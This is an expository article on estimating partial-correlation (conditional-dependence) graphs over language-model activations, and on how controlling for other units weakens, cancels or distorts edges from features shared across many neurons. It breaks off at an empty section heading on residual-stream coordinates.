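# Conditional-dependence graphs over neural network activations, and what they do to structure shared by many units

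## Activations, superposition and partial correlation

In a conditional-dependence graph, each node is a variable, and an edge joins two variables that remain statistically related after controlling for all the others. Biologists estimate these graphs to guess which genes regulate one another, neuroscientists to relate brain regions, and psychologists to relate symptoms. More recently, interpretability researchers have begun to estimate them over the activations of language models. The method may not carry over, because networks tend to spread one piece of information over many internal variables, and controlling for all the other variables might remove the information researchers are looking for.

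### Neurons, features and superposition

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a list of numbers called activations. In a language model, the input is text split into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer computes a new list for each token. A neuron is one entry in a list to which the network applies a non-linear function, entry by entry. A simple example of such a function is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

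Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, also have a residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all previous layers. Each layer reads from the stream through one linear map and adds its result back through another. A single feed-forward (MLP) layer, which is where the neurons are, typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has coordinates, so the neurons must share them. The choice of coordinates is also arbitrary, because the model behaves exactly the same if one rotates the stream and rotates every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match. Rotating the neurons would generally change the model's behavior, because the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately.

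Call any single activation variable that serves as a node in a graph a *unit*, whether it is a neuron, a residual-stream coordinate or a feature that some later procedure has learned. A *feature* is a property of the input that the network represents, for instance that the text is in French. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, take features to be directions in activation space, so that the activation vector is a weighted sum

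$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$ and $f_i$ measures how strongly the feature is present. Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, give a simple demonstration with an image model. The activations for a picture of an elephant, added to those for a picture of a pink ball, come close to the activations for a picture of both. The pixels show no such additivity. Some features do not fit the scheme (days of the week seem to lie on a circle in a two-dimensional subspace), but most work on the subject assumes it.

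A feature's direction can align with a single neuron, but it generally has small components on many units, which then vary together as the feature appears and disappears. A direction with components on many units is a *shared direction*.

*Superposition* means storing more features than there are units. A space of $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ mutually perpendicular directions, so any more features must overlap with others. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were often active, the network kept only the two most important. It began to store extra features, in directions that were not all perpendicular, when each feature was active only rarely.

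*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case in which superposition works as long as features are seldom active together. Three features lie in a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If only the first is active, with strength $t$, projecting onto the three directions gives $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. A ReLU sets the two negative values to zero, so the recovery is perfect. If all three are equally active, their vectors cancel, and the result is the same as if none were active.

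A neuron can respond to several unrelated features without superposition, as Shi and colleagues explain. Take two features that each occupy one neuron and rotate the pair by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, yet the feature directions are still perpendicular and there are no more features than neurons. This matters for a graph over units because spreading one feature over many units makes those units correlate, with or without superposition. Superposition adds a second difficulty, since each unit then carries parts of many features and its correlations mix them all. Nobody has measured how much of the mixing in real language models comes from superposition and how much from rotation alone. The spreading is easier to document. In an experiment by Gurnee and colleagues on the Pythia language models, which Shi and colleagues review, individual early neurons responded to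 a given compound word but also to unrelated phrases, while the sum of three neurons picked out one such word almost perfectly.

A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is the usual tool for undoing the mixture. It is a second, small network that takes an activation vector $h$ and computes

$$z = \sigma(Uh + b), \qquad \hat h = Dz + c,$$

where $\sigma$ is a non-linear function such as the ReLU, and $z$ has many more entries than $h$. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat h$ towards $h$ while keeping most entries of $z$ at zero. The columns of $D$ form a dictionary of directions, and each entry of the dictionary, together with its activation on every token, is an *SAE feature*. The dictionaries can be very large: one for the model Claude 3 Sonnet has 34 million entries, of which roughly 12 million ever fire.

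An SAE feature may not be a feature of the network, which is why Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent". They also cite a finding that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. An SAE can also split one feature into several entries, which reintroduces redundancy into the representation it was meant to clean up.

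### Correlation and partial correlation

The *covariance* of two units is the average, over many tokens, of the product of their deviations from their means. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, which lies between $-1$ and $1$. For $p$ units the covariances fill a $p \times p$ matrix $\Sigma$, with the variances on its diagonal.

Correlation doesn't distinguish two units that are related directly from two that merely follow a third. *Partial correlation* is meant to make this distinction. *A Partial Correlation Spike-and-Slab Estimator for Sparse Gaussian Graphical Models* (Arenaza, Samengo and Risau-Gusman, 2026) gives both of its standard definitions. The first uses linear regression to predict unit $i$ and unit $j$ separately from all the units except $i$ and $j$, then subtracts each prediction from the unit's actual value. The partial correlation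 is the correlation between the two remainders.

The second definition replaces all those regressions by one matrix inversion. The *precision matrix* $\Omega = \Sigma^{-1}$ is the inverse of the covariance matrix, and the partial correlation is

$$r_{ij} = -\frac{\Omega_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Omega_{ii}\,\Omega_{jj}}}.$$

The two agree because the covariance matrix of the residuals is the inverse of the 2-by-2 block of $\Omega$ for $i$ and $j$. Inverting a 2-by-2 matrix swaps its diagonal entries and flips the sign of its off-diagonal entries, which produces the minus sign in the formula.

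Waldorp and Marsman (2020), in *Relations between networks, regression, partial correlation, and latent variable model*, illustrate the idea with three variables. Variable 1 has variance 2, and variables 2 and 3 each have variance 1.5. The covariance is $-1$ between variable 1 and each of the other two, and 0.5 between variables 2 and 3. Inverting this covariance matrix gives a precision matrix $\Omega$ with ones on the diagonal, $\Omega_{12} = \Omega_{13} = 0.5$ and $\Omega_{23} = 0$.

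Units 2 and 3 therefore correlate at $0.5/1.5 = 1/3$, but their partial correlation given unit 1 is zero because their entry in $\Omega$ is zero.

To construct these numbers, let unit 1 have variance 2, and let units 2 and 3 each equal $-\tfrac12$ times unit 1 plus independent noise of variance 1. When unit 1 goes up, units 2 and 3 both tend to go down, so they correlate although neither influences the other. Regressing each of them on unit 1 recovers the coefficient $-\tfrac12$. Subtracting the predictions leaves only the two noise terms, whose covariance is $0.5 - (-1)(-1)/2 = 0$. Unit 1 is said to explain away the correlation between units 2 and 3 because none of it remains once we know the value of unit 1.

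The other two pairs remain linked. Units 1 and 2 have a correlation of about $-0.58$ and a partial correlation of $-0.5$, as do units 1 and 3. The graph is therefore a chain, 2–1–3, and the correlation between units 2 and 3 is the product of the correlations along it, $(-0.58)^2 \approx 1/3$.

The explanation depends on unit 1 being in the graph. If we had recorded only units 2 and 3, there would be nothing to control for, so their partial correlation would equal their plain correlation of $1/3$, and an edge would appear. An edge always means that two units are related given the other units in the graph.

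What a missing edge means depends on the distribution of the activations. If the units are jointly Gaussian (every linear combination of them is normally distributed), a partial correlation of zero means that the two units are conditionally independent, so once all the others are known, knowing one gives no information about the other. For other distributions, it means only that no linear relation remains. For example, suppose unit A takes positive and negative values symmetrically, and unit B fires whenever A is far from zero in either direction. B then depends entirely on A, but their correlation is zero.

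Partial correlation can also be nonzero when two variables are conditionally independent. Suppose B and C both respond to the magnitude of A, each with its own noise. They are independent given A, but a linear prediction from A removes none of their shared variation. B and C therefore keep a positive partial correlation that a suitable nonlinear regression would remove.

Neural activations are not Gaussian, and SAE features are extremely far from it. The LessWrong post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes* examines one layer of Google's Gemma 2 27B, where an average token activated about 134 of roughly 131,000 features. A common way to handle non-Gaussian data is to replace each variable by its ranks, as *Scalable partial information decomposition for symptom networks via supervised embeddings* (2026) does for medical symptoms. This method assumes that each observed variable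 is a strictly increasing function of an underlying Gaussian variable. SAE features violate that assumption, because a strictly increasing function cannot turn a Gaussian variable into one that is exactly zero on nearly every token.

### What people want from the graph

The *conditional-dependence graph* has an edge between every two units that remain dependent given all the others. In the Gaussian case, these are the pairs with a non-zero partial correlation. In practice, researchers often use partial correlation, or a regression that approximates it, as a stand-in for conditional dependence. Under mild conditions, a unit's neighbours contain everything that the rest of the graph can contribute to predicting it, a property that *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (Drton and Maathuis, 2016) states for such graphs in general. A few edges per unit may therefore summarise a correlation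 matrix in which almost every entry is non-zero.

Conditional-dependence graphs appeal to interpretability researchers because they list direct relations between units, rather than every pair that rises and falls together. The LessWrong post begins with the observation that SAE features are redundant, splitting and duplicating one another, and argues that neither the angle between two features nor their correlation models conditional dependence. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features*, a paper at ICML 2026, looks for organisation among the features in the dictionary.

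*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reduces each SAE feature to on or off and fits an Ising model, whose pairwise couplings play the role that precision matrix entries play for Gaussian variables. According to the paper, the couplings keep the direct interactions, while "indirect correlations induced by superposition are factored out by construction". This is useful if superposition merely obscures the relations of interest, but it is a concern if the researcher is looking for a direction that many units share.

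An edge also doesn't always mean that two units are directly connected. Controlling for other units removes correlation due to a common cause, but it can create correlation between units that have a common effect. Let units A and B be independent with variance 1, and let unit C be their sum plus independent noise of variance 1. A and B have correlation 0, but their partial correlation given C is $-\tfrac12$, because at a fixed value of C, a higher A implies a lower B on average. The graph then has an edge between A and B, although their only relation is that both feed into C.

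Genetics gives some idea of how well such graphs track real mechanisms. Drton and Maathuis estimated one for 87 genes of the bacterium *E. coli* and obtained 352 edges, 24 of which matched one of the 124 known interactions among those genes. A random choice of 352 edges would match as many only about once in 7,000 tries, so the graph had picked up a signal, but it missed four fifths of the known interactions.

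Interpretability researchers hope to find a mechanism called a *circuit*. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph of the model's computational graph that implements a specific behaviour, such as copying a token from earlier in the text. The nodes are usually whole components (attention heads, which move information between tokens, and MLP blocks), and an edge means that one component reads another's output.

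Researchers establish a circuit by intervening on the model. In activation patching, they run the model on a prompt and on an altered version of it, then copy one component's activation from one run into the other to see whether the output changes. A conditional-dependence graph is built from activations observed without intervention, and its edges have no direction. Two neurons in the same layer can share an edge although no connection runs between them. Such edges might still help researchers find a circuit, but only if the graph captures the structure they care about.

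In the three-unit example, the common cause was itself a node, so the regression could subtract it directly. A feature is usually not a node, but the regression can still estimate it from many neurons. If a hundred neurons each carry a little of one feature plus some noise of their own, any two of them correlate only because of the feature. The other ninety-eight together give a good estimate of the feature, and the regression subtracts that estimate from the two.

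Psychologists have already debated this about symptoms. Forbes, Wright, Markon and Krueger objected that partial correlation removes whatever a pair shares with the rest of the network, so the edges in a large network consist mostly of error. Waldorp and Marsman wrote their paper to show that the objection is wrong. The same question applies to what remains between any two of the hundred neurons when the other ninety-eight are held fixed.

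## What controlling for other units does to one shared direction

If every two of the hundred neurons correlate at 0.5, then any two of them have a partial correlation of 0.01 after controlling for the other ninety-eight. The partial correlation would be 0.33 with three neurons and 0.001 with a thousand, so it shrinks as neurons are added but never reaches zero. These figures come from the one-factor model, the simplest description of a shared direction. Psychologists have long used this model to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others.

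### One feature, many units

Suppose that one feature drives $p$ units, so that the activation of unit $i$ is

$$x_i = \lambda_i f + e_i.$$

Here $f$ is the strength of the feature on a given token. The *loading* $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly unit $i$ responds to the feature, and $e_i$ is noise, independent of the feature and of the noise in every other unit. We choose scales so that $f$ and each $e_i$ have variance 1. The vector $\lambda$ of loadings is the shared direction. In a real layer, much of the "noise" in a neuron would be other features, which also spread over many neurons. Modeling them would require several factors, but one is enough to show what the regression does.

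To get the covariance of units $i$ and $j$, multiply $\lambda_i f + e_i$ by $\lambda_j f + e_j$ and average. Three of the four terms contain independent noise and average to zero, which leaves $\lambda_i\lambda_j$. The variance of a unit is $\lambda_i^2 + 1$, because its noise does not cancel against itself. In matrix form,

$$\Sigma = \lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T} + I,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix.

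The inverse has the same shape. Try $I - c\,\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}$ for some number $c$, and write $s = \lambda^{\mathsf T}\lambda$ for the sum of the squared loadings. Multiplying out gives

$$(I + \lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T})(I - c\,\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}) = I + (1 - c - cs)\,\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}.$$

The second term disappears when $c = 1/(1+s)$, so the precision matrix is

$$\Omega = I - \frac{\lambda\lambda^{\mathsf T}}{1+s}.$$

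Waldorp and Marsman check this on three units with loadings 1, 0.5 and 0.5, for which $s = 1.5$. Unit 1 has variance 2, and the other two each have variance 1.25. On the diagonal of $\Omega$, unit 1 gets 0.6 and the others get 0.9. Dividing each covariance by $-(1+s) = -2.5$ gives the remaining entries:

| Pair | Covariance | Entry in $\Omega$ | Plain correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
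| Unit 1 with unit 2 or 3 | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.32 | 0.27 |
| Unit 2 with unit 3 | 0.25 | −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

An off-diagonal entry of $\Omega$ is $-\lambda_i\lambda_j/(1+s)$, which is zero only if one of the two units doesn't respond to the feature. The graph therefore joins every pair of units that respond to it, even though no unit in the model influences any other. The edges remain because the feature, unlike the common cause in the earlier three-unit chain, is not a node, and the other units give only a noisy estimate of it. Achim (2025), in *Bind Recovery of Sparse Factor Structures by Signal Cancellation*, considers three variables, A, B and C, that correlate at 0.5 because of one factor. The best linear prediction of both A and B from C is half of C. Subtracting this prediction from each leaves two remainders with variance 0.75 and covariance 0.25. Half of that covariance comes from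 the factor, because subtracting half of C doesn't fully remove it. The other half comes from C's own noise, which the subtraction adds to both remainders. Their correlation is $0.25/0.75 = 0.33$.

The balance between the two parts changes with a hundred units. If all the loadings are 1, every pair correlates at 0.5, and the regression subtracts from each of the two chosen units the sum of the other ninety-eight, divided by 99. Each remainder still contains $f/99$ of the feature, which contributes $1/99^2$ to their covariance. The noise of the ninety-eight units contributes $98/99^2$, so about 99% of the covariance between the two remainders comes from noise in the units the regression controlled for.

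### Weaker edges, better predictions

When all loadings are equal, every pair of units has the same plain correlation $r = \lambda^2/(1+\lambda^2)$. Converting $\Omega$ into partial correlations gives

$$r_{ij} = \frac{r}{1+(p-2)\,r}$$

for every pair. At $r = 0.5$ this is exactly $1/p$.

A regression of one unit on all the others meanwhile gets better as units are added. The variance that it explains is a sum over the predictors, in which each contributes its regression coefficient times its covariance with the target, divided by the target's variance. With equal loadings, each coefficient equals the partial correlation. There are $p-1$ predictors, each correlating with the target at $r$, so the explained share is

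$$R^2 = \frac{(p-1)\,r^2}{1+(p-2)\,r}.$$

This approaches $r$ as $p$ grows. At $r = 0.5$ it approaches one half, the share of each unit's variance that comes from the feature. The rest is the unit's own noise, which no other unit can predict.

The following table gives both quantities for $r = 0.5$, with the approximate number of independent tokens needed to detect one edge.

| Units | Partial correlation | Variance explained by all the others | Tokens, testing one pair | Tokens, corrected for all pairs |
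|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 70 | 90 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.45 | 790 | 1,700 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.495 | 79,000 | 280,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.4995 | 7.8 million | 38 million |

The token counts follow from the standard error of an estimated correlation, which is $1/\sqrt{N-1}$ for two unrelated variables and $N$ observations, a formula that Achim uses. Controlling for other units reduces the effective number of observations by roughly one per unit, which hardly matters here. A test at the 5% level accepts an edge when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For a true edge to pass in four samples out of five, its value must be 2.8 standard errors from zero, which is 0.84 beyond that threshold. An edge of 0.001 therefore requires $(2.8/0.001)^2$, or about 7.8 million, tokens. About 30 tokens are enough to detect the plain correlation of 0.5 between the same two units.

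A thousand units form 499,500 pairs, and at the 5% level about 25,000 of them would pass the test even if no two units were related. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the 5% by the number of pairs, which raises the threshold to 5.33 standard errors. Epskamp and Fried (2016) warn in *A Tutorial on Regularized Partial Correlation Networks* that such corrections reduce statistical power, and here the correction raises the number of tokens required nearly fivefold, to 38 million.

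For a language model, 38 million tokens is a modest amount of text, but the real requirement is higher because neighbouring tokens come from the same passage and are not independent. The requirement also grows slightly faster than the square of the number of units. Ten thousand units would need about 4.8 billion tokens after correction.

A sample of 10,000 tokens is too small to recover the correct graph for the thousand units. A regression on the other 999 units would explain about 44% of a unit's variance on new text, so the shared direction is clearly present, but the standard error of each partial correlation is about 0.01, ten times the true value. Testing every pair at the 5% level would give a graph of about 25,500 edges. All of them would be real, since every pair is connected, but almost any other selection of pairs would have been as likely. About 39% of the edges would have the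 wrong sign, and a second sample of 10,000 tokens would reproduce only about one edge in twenty. Collecting far more data would eventually produce the correct graph, but all 499,500 pairs in it have an edge of the same strength, so it is no use as a short list of direct relations.

### The dispute over symptom networks

Psychologists met the same problem with far fewer variables. In the network view of mental disorders, symptoms such as insomnia, fatigue and sad mood influence one another directly. In the older view, the symptoms occur together because an unobserved condition such as depression causes them all. Supporters of the network view began estimating partial correlations between symptoms to find the direct influences.

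Forbes, Wright and colleagues challenged these results in *Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability* (2017). They found that only 13% to 21% of the edges were consistent in networks of symptoms, including symptoms of major depression, and named measurement error in the individual symptoms as a likely cause. Borsboom and colleagues replied the same year with a reanalysis, *False alarm?*, and the critics answered with *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility*.

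In a 2019 paper that Waldorp and Marsman quote, the critics made the theoretical objection that controlling for the other symptoms removes shared variance. They argued that the more symptoms a network contains, the less shared variance remains for any pair, until the edges are mostly "random and systematic error".

Waldorp and Marsman answered with the one-factor model, in which a single factor accounts for every correlation and no two variables share anything that is theirs alone. Data from this model produce a complete graph, but would produce an empty one if partial correlations kept only what is unique to a pair. The result doesn't require Gaussian variables. Waldorp and Marsman cite a theorem from Holland and Rosenbaum's *Conditional Association and Unidimensionality in Monotone Latent Variable Models* (1985), which covers any model where higher values of a single unobserved variable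 make every observed one more likely to be high.

They also argued that partial correlations lose no information. The covariance matrix and the precision matrix are inverses, so either one determines the other exactly. And a regression uses everything that the predictors have in common with the target, even where the predictors overlap. They illustrated this by simulating 100 cases in which $X_3$ equals $X_1 + 2X_2$ plus noise, and $X_1$ and $X_2$ are slightly correlated. The two predictors explained 87.4% of the variance of $X_3$, with $X_1$ contributing 22.4 percentage points and $X_2$ contributing 65.0. They then removed from $X_2$ whatever it shared with $X_1$ and reran the regression. The total was still 87.4%, but $X_1$ now contributed 30.5 points and $X_2$ contributed 56.9, because the overlap was now counted under $X_1$.

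Both arguments are correct, but they concern the whole matrix or the whole regression, whereas the critics were worried about single edges. The difference matters in a large graph. With a thousand units that all have loadings of 1, each off-diagonal entry of the precision matrix is about $-0.001$, and together these entries encode plain correlations of 0.5. Halving every off-diagonal entry while leaving the diagonal alone reduces the correlations implied by the matrix to about 0.001. This almost eliminates the shared direction, even though each entry changes by only 0.0005, which is far too little to notice in any one edge.

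The loss is so severe because the shared direction depends on all the entries adding up. Along $\lambda$, the variance of the activations is $1+s = 1001$, and the precision matrix stores its reciprocal, about 0.001, as the difference between a diagonal entry of 0.999 and the sum of 999 small entries, about 0.998. Halving the small entries raises the difference to 0.5, which implies a variance of 2. Inversion recovers the covariance matrix exactly only if all the edges are kept at full precision. Researchers who delete weak edges to make a graph readable break this condition, and so do the penalised estimators that most of them use. Waldorp and Marsman warn that such an estimator would wrongly delete edges from a one-factor graph. Epskamp, Kruis and Marsman (2017), in *Estimating psychopathological networks*, caution that a sparse result from a method that assumes sparsity is not evidence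 that the true network is sparse.

In the separate dispute over replication, commentators argued that the differences between networks were not statistically significant and so might not be real. In a 2021 reply, *On Unreplicable Inferences in Psychopathology Symptom Networks*, Forbes and colleagues answered that inferences which fail to replicate undermine the networks whether or not the differences are significant. *Learning to Live With Sampling Variability* gives what seems the most sensible reading, that the replication rates found in psychology are about what one should expect, because going from plain to partial correlations necessarily increases sampling variability and lowers power. On this account, the method still works but needs more data than plain correlation does.

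### Why the edges always shrink

Three of Waldorp and Marsman's points (the complete graph, the exact inverse and the undiminished regression) are compatible with edges of any size. Van Bork, Grasman and Waldorp (2018) put a limit on their size in *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations*. They proved that in a one-factor model, every partial correlation is closer to zero than the corresponding plain correlation, whatever the loadings.

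The proof is short. Rescale all units to variance 1, so that each loading becomes the unit's correlation with the factor and lies strictly between $-1$ and $1$. The plain correlation of units 1 and 2 is then $\lambda_1\lambda_2$, and their partial correlation is

$$\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_2\,(1-K)}{\sqrt{1-\lambda_1^2K}\,\sqrt{1-\lambda_2^2K}}, \qquad K = \frac{\sum_k \lambda_k^2/(1-\lambda_k^2)}{1+\sum_k \lambda_k^2/(1-\lambda_k^2)},$$

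where the sums run over all the other units. $K$ is the share of the factor's variance that the other units can jointly predict. It lies between 0 and 1 because it has the form $t/(1+t)$ with $t$ positive. The numerator is the plain correlation multiplied by $1-K$. Each square root in the denominator is larger than $\sqrt{1-K}$, because $\lambda_1^2$ and $\lambda_2^2$ are below 1, so the denominator as a whole is larger than $1-K$. The fraction must therefore be smaller in size than $\lambda_1\lambda_2$.

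With one shared direction, the partial correlation also keeps the same sign as the plain one. Other structures can make the partial correlation stronger than the plain one or reverse its sign, as in the example of two independent units and their sum. Van Bork and colleagues give the example of three variables with two positive correlations and one negative, a pattern that no choice of loadings on a single factor can produce. If controlling for the other neurons clearly strengthens an edge or flips its sign, one shared direction can't fully explain the correlations.

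Adding units that carry the feature raises $K$ towards 1, and the partial correlation goes to zero. Junker and Ellis (1997) proved the general version of this limit in *A characterization of monotone unidimensional latent variable models*. The dependence between any two variables that share a hidden variable vanishes as one conditions on more variables that depend on it, because infinitely many noisy indicators together measure the hidden variable exactly. Waldorp and Marsman report this result and a similar one that Louis Guttman published in 1953, and they accept the consequence that a one-factor graph with infinitely many variables has no edges. ReLU neurons with positive loadings fit the general version, since their activations never fall as the feature gets stronger. But the limit concerns full conditional dependence, so partial correlations between non-Gaussian activations need not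 vanish.

So the graph is complete at every finite size and empty in the limit, and how well the critics' description fits depends on the number of variables. With ten symptoms that correlate at 0.5, each edge is 0.1, and a survey of 1,700 people can detect most of them. Epskamp and Fried advise readers of such networks to treat a cluster of connected nodes as a possible sign of an unobserved common cause, which is reasonable at that size. With a hundred variables at the same correlation, each edge is 0.01, and detecting them takes more people than most psychological studies can recruit. With a thousand, the critics' description of the edges is close to right, but they were wrong to infer that the shared variance was no longer in the matrix.

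### Where a layer of neurons falls

GPT-2 small, one of the smaller language models that researchers study, has 3,072 neurons in each MLP layer. To see how near this is to the limit, rewrite the formula for equal correlations as

$$r_{ij} = \frac{1}{p - 2 + 1/r}.$$

If all 3,072 neurons carried one feature and correlated at $r = 0.5$, each edge would have a partial correlation of 0.000326. If they correlated at only $r = 0.01$, it would be 0.000315. The plain correlations differ by a factor of fifty, but the partial correlations differ by only about 3%. Once $p$, the number of units that carry the feature, is much larger than $1/r$, each edge depends almost entirely on $p$, so a strong shared direction and a weak one give practically the same graph.

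$p$ should count only the units that carry the feature, because the others have loadings of zero and drop out of the calculation. For a feature on 300 of the 3,072 neurons, the edges would be about 0.003 at $r = 0.5$. For the compound words that Gurnee and colleagues could pick out by summing three neurons, they could be as high as 0.33. Controlling for other units therefore weakens edges most for the most widely shared features, so a graph over neurons will tend to show features that a few neurons carry and miss those that hundreds carry, even if the widely shared features account for much more of the layer's variance.

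Waldorp and Marsman's condition for an empty graph is that the sum of squared loadings, $s$, grows without bound, and widening a layer doesn't guarantee this. A wider layer might instead spread a feature of fixed total strength more thinly. Suppose $s = 10$ and a thousand neurons share it equally. Any two of them then have a plain correlation of 0.0099 and a partial correlation of 0.00091, about eleven times smaller. When each loading is small, controlling for the other units divides the correlation by roughly $1+s$. If $s$ is well below 1, this barely reduces the correlation, but such a feature would hardly show up in the plain correlations either.

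Unequal loadings can preserve part of the shared structure in the graph. Suppose ninety-nine neurons have equal loadings and pairwise correlations of 0.5, and we add a unit that records the shared feature almost without noise. Its loading is just below 1. Van Bork and colleagues exclude a loading of exactly 1 on their rescaled units, because the factor would then be an observed variable. The edges among the neurons, which were about 0.01, practically vanish because the new unit accounts for nearly all the correlation between them. Each neuron instead has an edge of about 0.1 to the new unit, so the shared direction appears in the graph as a hub with ninety-nine neighbours.

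## Choosing the units: neurons, residual coordinates or learned features

As the hub example suggests, the choice of nodes limits what a conditional-dependence graph can contain. Neurons and residual-stream coordinates are easy to use because the model already computes them, but each has a flaw that more data can't fix.

### Features that leave no correlation

Take the three features that lie in a plane at 120 degrees to one another, and let the two axes of the plane be two neurons, A and B. The neurons can take negative values here, as they do before a ReLU. If feature 1 points along A's axis, then

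$$A = f_1 - \tfrac12 f_2 - \tfrac12 f_3, \qquad B = \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} f_2 - \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} f_3.$$

If the features are independent with variance 1, each neuron has variance 1.5. Feature 2 contributes $-\sqrt3/4$ to the covariance of A and B, and feature 3 contributes $+\sqrt3/4$, so the covariance is zero. The covariance matrix is 1.5 times the identity and its inverse is the identity divided by 1.5, so the correlation and the partial correlation are both zero. The graph has two isolated nodes, although both neurons carry features 2 and 3.

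Controlling for other units did no damage here, because the covariance already held no trace of the features. This is worse than the one-factor case, where the covariance matrix contained the whole shared direction and only the individual edges were faint. The same cancellation happens with five equal features at the corners of a regular pentagon, and with two perpendicular pairs of opposite directions. Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks first arranged features in such opposite pairs when superposition began.

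Unequal feature variances can break the symmetry. Doubling the variance of feature 2 gives the neurons a correlation of −0.22, but doubling the variance of feature 1 leaves them uncorrelated because feature 1 affects only A. Correlations between features can also break the symmetry. If features 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.5, the neurons have a correlation of 0.35, but if all three pairs of features are equally correlated, the contributions cancel again. Features in a real model surely differ in strength and in how often they occur together, so exact cancellation should be rare. However, the edges that do appear measure the imbalance between features, since the neurons share the same features whether their correlation is −0.22 or zero.

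A and B are still dependent. Whenever feature 1 is off and only one of the others is on, A equals $-|B|/\sqrt3$, so the size of B determines A regardless of B's sign. A graph of full conditional dependence would have the edge that partial correlation misses. This dependence relies on the features being sparse. If they were Gaussian, A and B would be independent, and no method could tell from the activations that there were three features. Correlation still barely detects the dependence after a ReLU. If each feature is active on 1% of tokens, always at strength 1, the two neurons then correlate at about −0.005.

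### Neurons that mix features

Partial correlation can also produce an edge between neurons that have nothing in common. Suppose neuron 1 carries feature $f_1$, neuron 2 carries an independent feature $f_2$, and neuron 3 carries their sum. Each feature has variance 1, and each neuron adds its own noise of variance 0.5. The covariance matrix is

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1.5 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

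Regressing neuron 1 or neuron 2 on neuron 3 gives a coefficient of $1/2.5 = 0.4$. Subtracting the predictions leaves remainders with variance $1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1$ and covariance $0 - 0.4 = -0.4$, so the partial correlation between neurons 1 and 2 is $-0.4/1.1 = -0.36$.

| Pair | Feature in common | Plain correlation | Partial correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons 1 and 2 | none | 0 | −0.36 |
| Neurons 1 and 3 | $f_1$ | 0.52 | 0.60 |
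| Neurons 2 and 3 | $f_2$ | 0.52 | 0.60 |

The arithmetic is the same as for two independent units that feed into a third, but here no neuron takes input from another, and all three could be in the same layer. Waldorp and Marsman interpret a non-zero partial correlation as one that no other variable can explain away. But neurons 1 and 2 are uncorrelated, and their partial correlation is non-zero only because it conditions on neuron 3. If the aim is to find neurons that share features, plain correlation gives the right answer in this case and partial correlation doesn't.

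Discarding negative edges would not solve the problem, because a neuron that carries $f_1 - f_2$ would create an edge of +0.36. The size of the effect also depends on the other neurons in the layer. With ten neurons that all carry $f_1 + f_2$, the false edge strengthens to −0.48. With one such neuron but nine more clean neurons for each feature, it shrinks to −0.008. If one neuron carries $f_1 + f_2$ and another carries $f_1 - f_2$, their effects cancel and the edge disappears. In a layer where most neurons mix many features, an edge between two neurons therefore depends on how all the other neurons mix features.

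### Layers with more neurons than inputs

Each feedforward (MLP) block of GPT-2 small takes 768 inputs $h$ and computes 3,072 pre-activations $u = Wh + b$, the neurons' values before the non-linear function. The covariance of $u$ is $W\Sigma_h W^{\mathsf T}$, where $\Sigma_h$ is the covariance of the inputs. This $3{,}072 \times 3{,}072$ matrix has rank at most 768 because a linear map can't add dimensions, a rule that *Student Guides Teacher* (2026) applies to these blocks. The matrix is therefore *singular*, meaning it has no inverse, so the pre-activations have no precision matrix.

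The regression definition also fails in this case. For any two neurons, the other 3,070 pre-activations normally determine all 768 inputs, and therefore the values of the two neurons. Both predictions are then perfect, so both remainders are zero and the partial correlation would be zero divided by zero.

Partial correlations can still be computed when $\Sigma$ has no inverse, but the result depends on the method. In the simplest case, $\Sigma = cP$, where $P$ projects onto a 768-dimensional subspace and all its diagonal entries equal $768/3{,}072 = 1/4$. The plain correlation of neurons $i$ and $j$ is then $4P_{ij}$. One common method replaces the inverse with the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the matrix only in the directions that have variance. Here the pseudo-inverse is $P/c$, and the formula for partial correlation gives $-4P_{ij}$, the plain correlation with its sign reversed. Another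 common method adds a tiny constant to the diagonal of $\Sigma$ before inverting. The inverse is then almost proportional to $I - P$, and the formula gives $\tfrac43 P_{ij}$, one third of the plain correlation with the same sign, so every edge has opposite signs in the two graphs.

The activation function can restore the missing rank. *RankFormer* (2026) proves that, with any continuous non-polynomial activation function, some choice of weights gives a two-layer network the full rank that the shape of its output allows. The covariance of neurons after a ReLU therefore need not be singular. *Student Guides Teacher* points out that a crumpled sheet of paper is still two-dimensional. This is compatible with full rank, because a curved surface can span many more directions than it has dimensions. Linear regression depends on the number of directions that the activations span.

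The curvature makes partial correlations computable, but it also changes what they measure. The 3,072 activations are still functions of 768 numbers. If 768 ReLU neurons with linearly independent weights are active on a token, their values determine the input and therefore every other neuron in the layer. When the other neurons leave no uncertainty about a pair, the two cannot be conditionally dependent in the strict sense. Their partial correlation can still be non-zero, but this shows only that the errors in predicting each one linearly from the other neurons are correlated. Restricting the graph to a few hundred neurons avoids this problem, but makes every neuron left out a possible hidden cause.

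### Residual-stream coordinates

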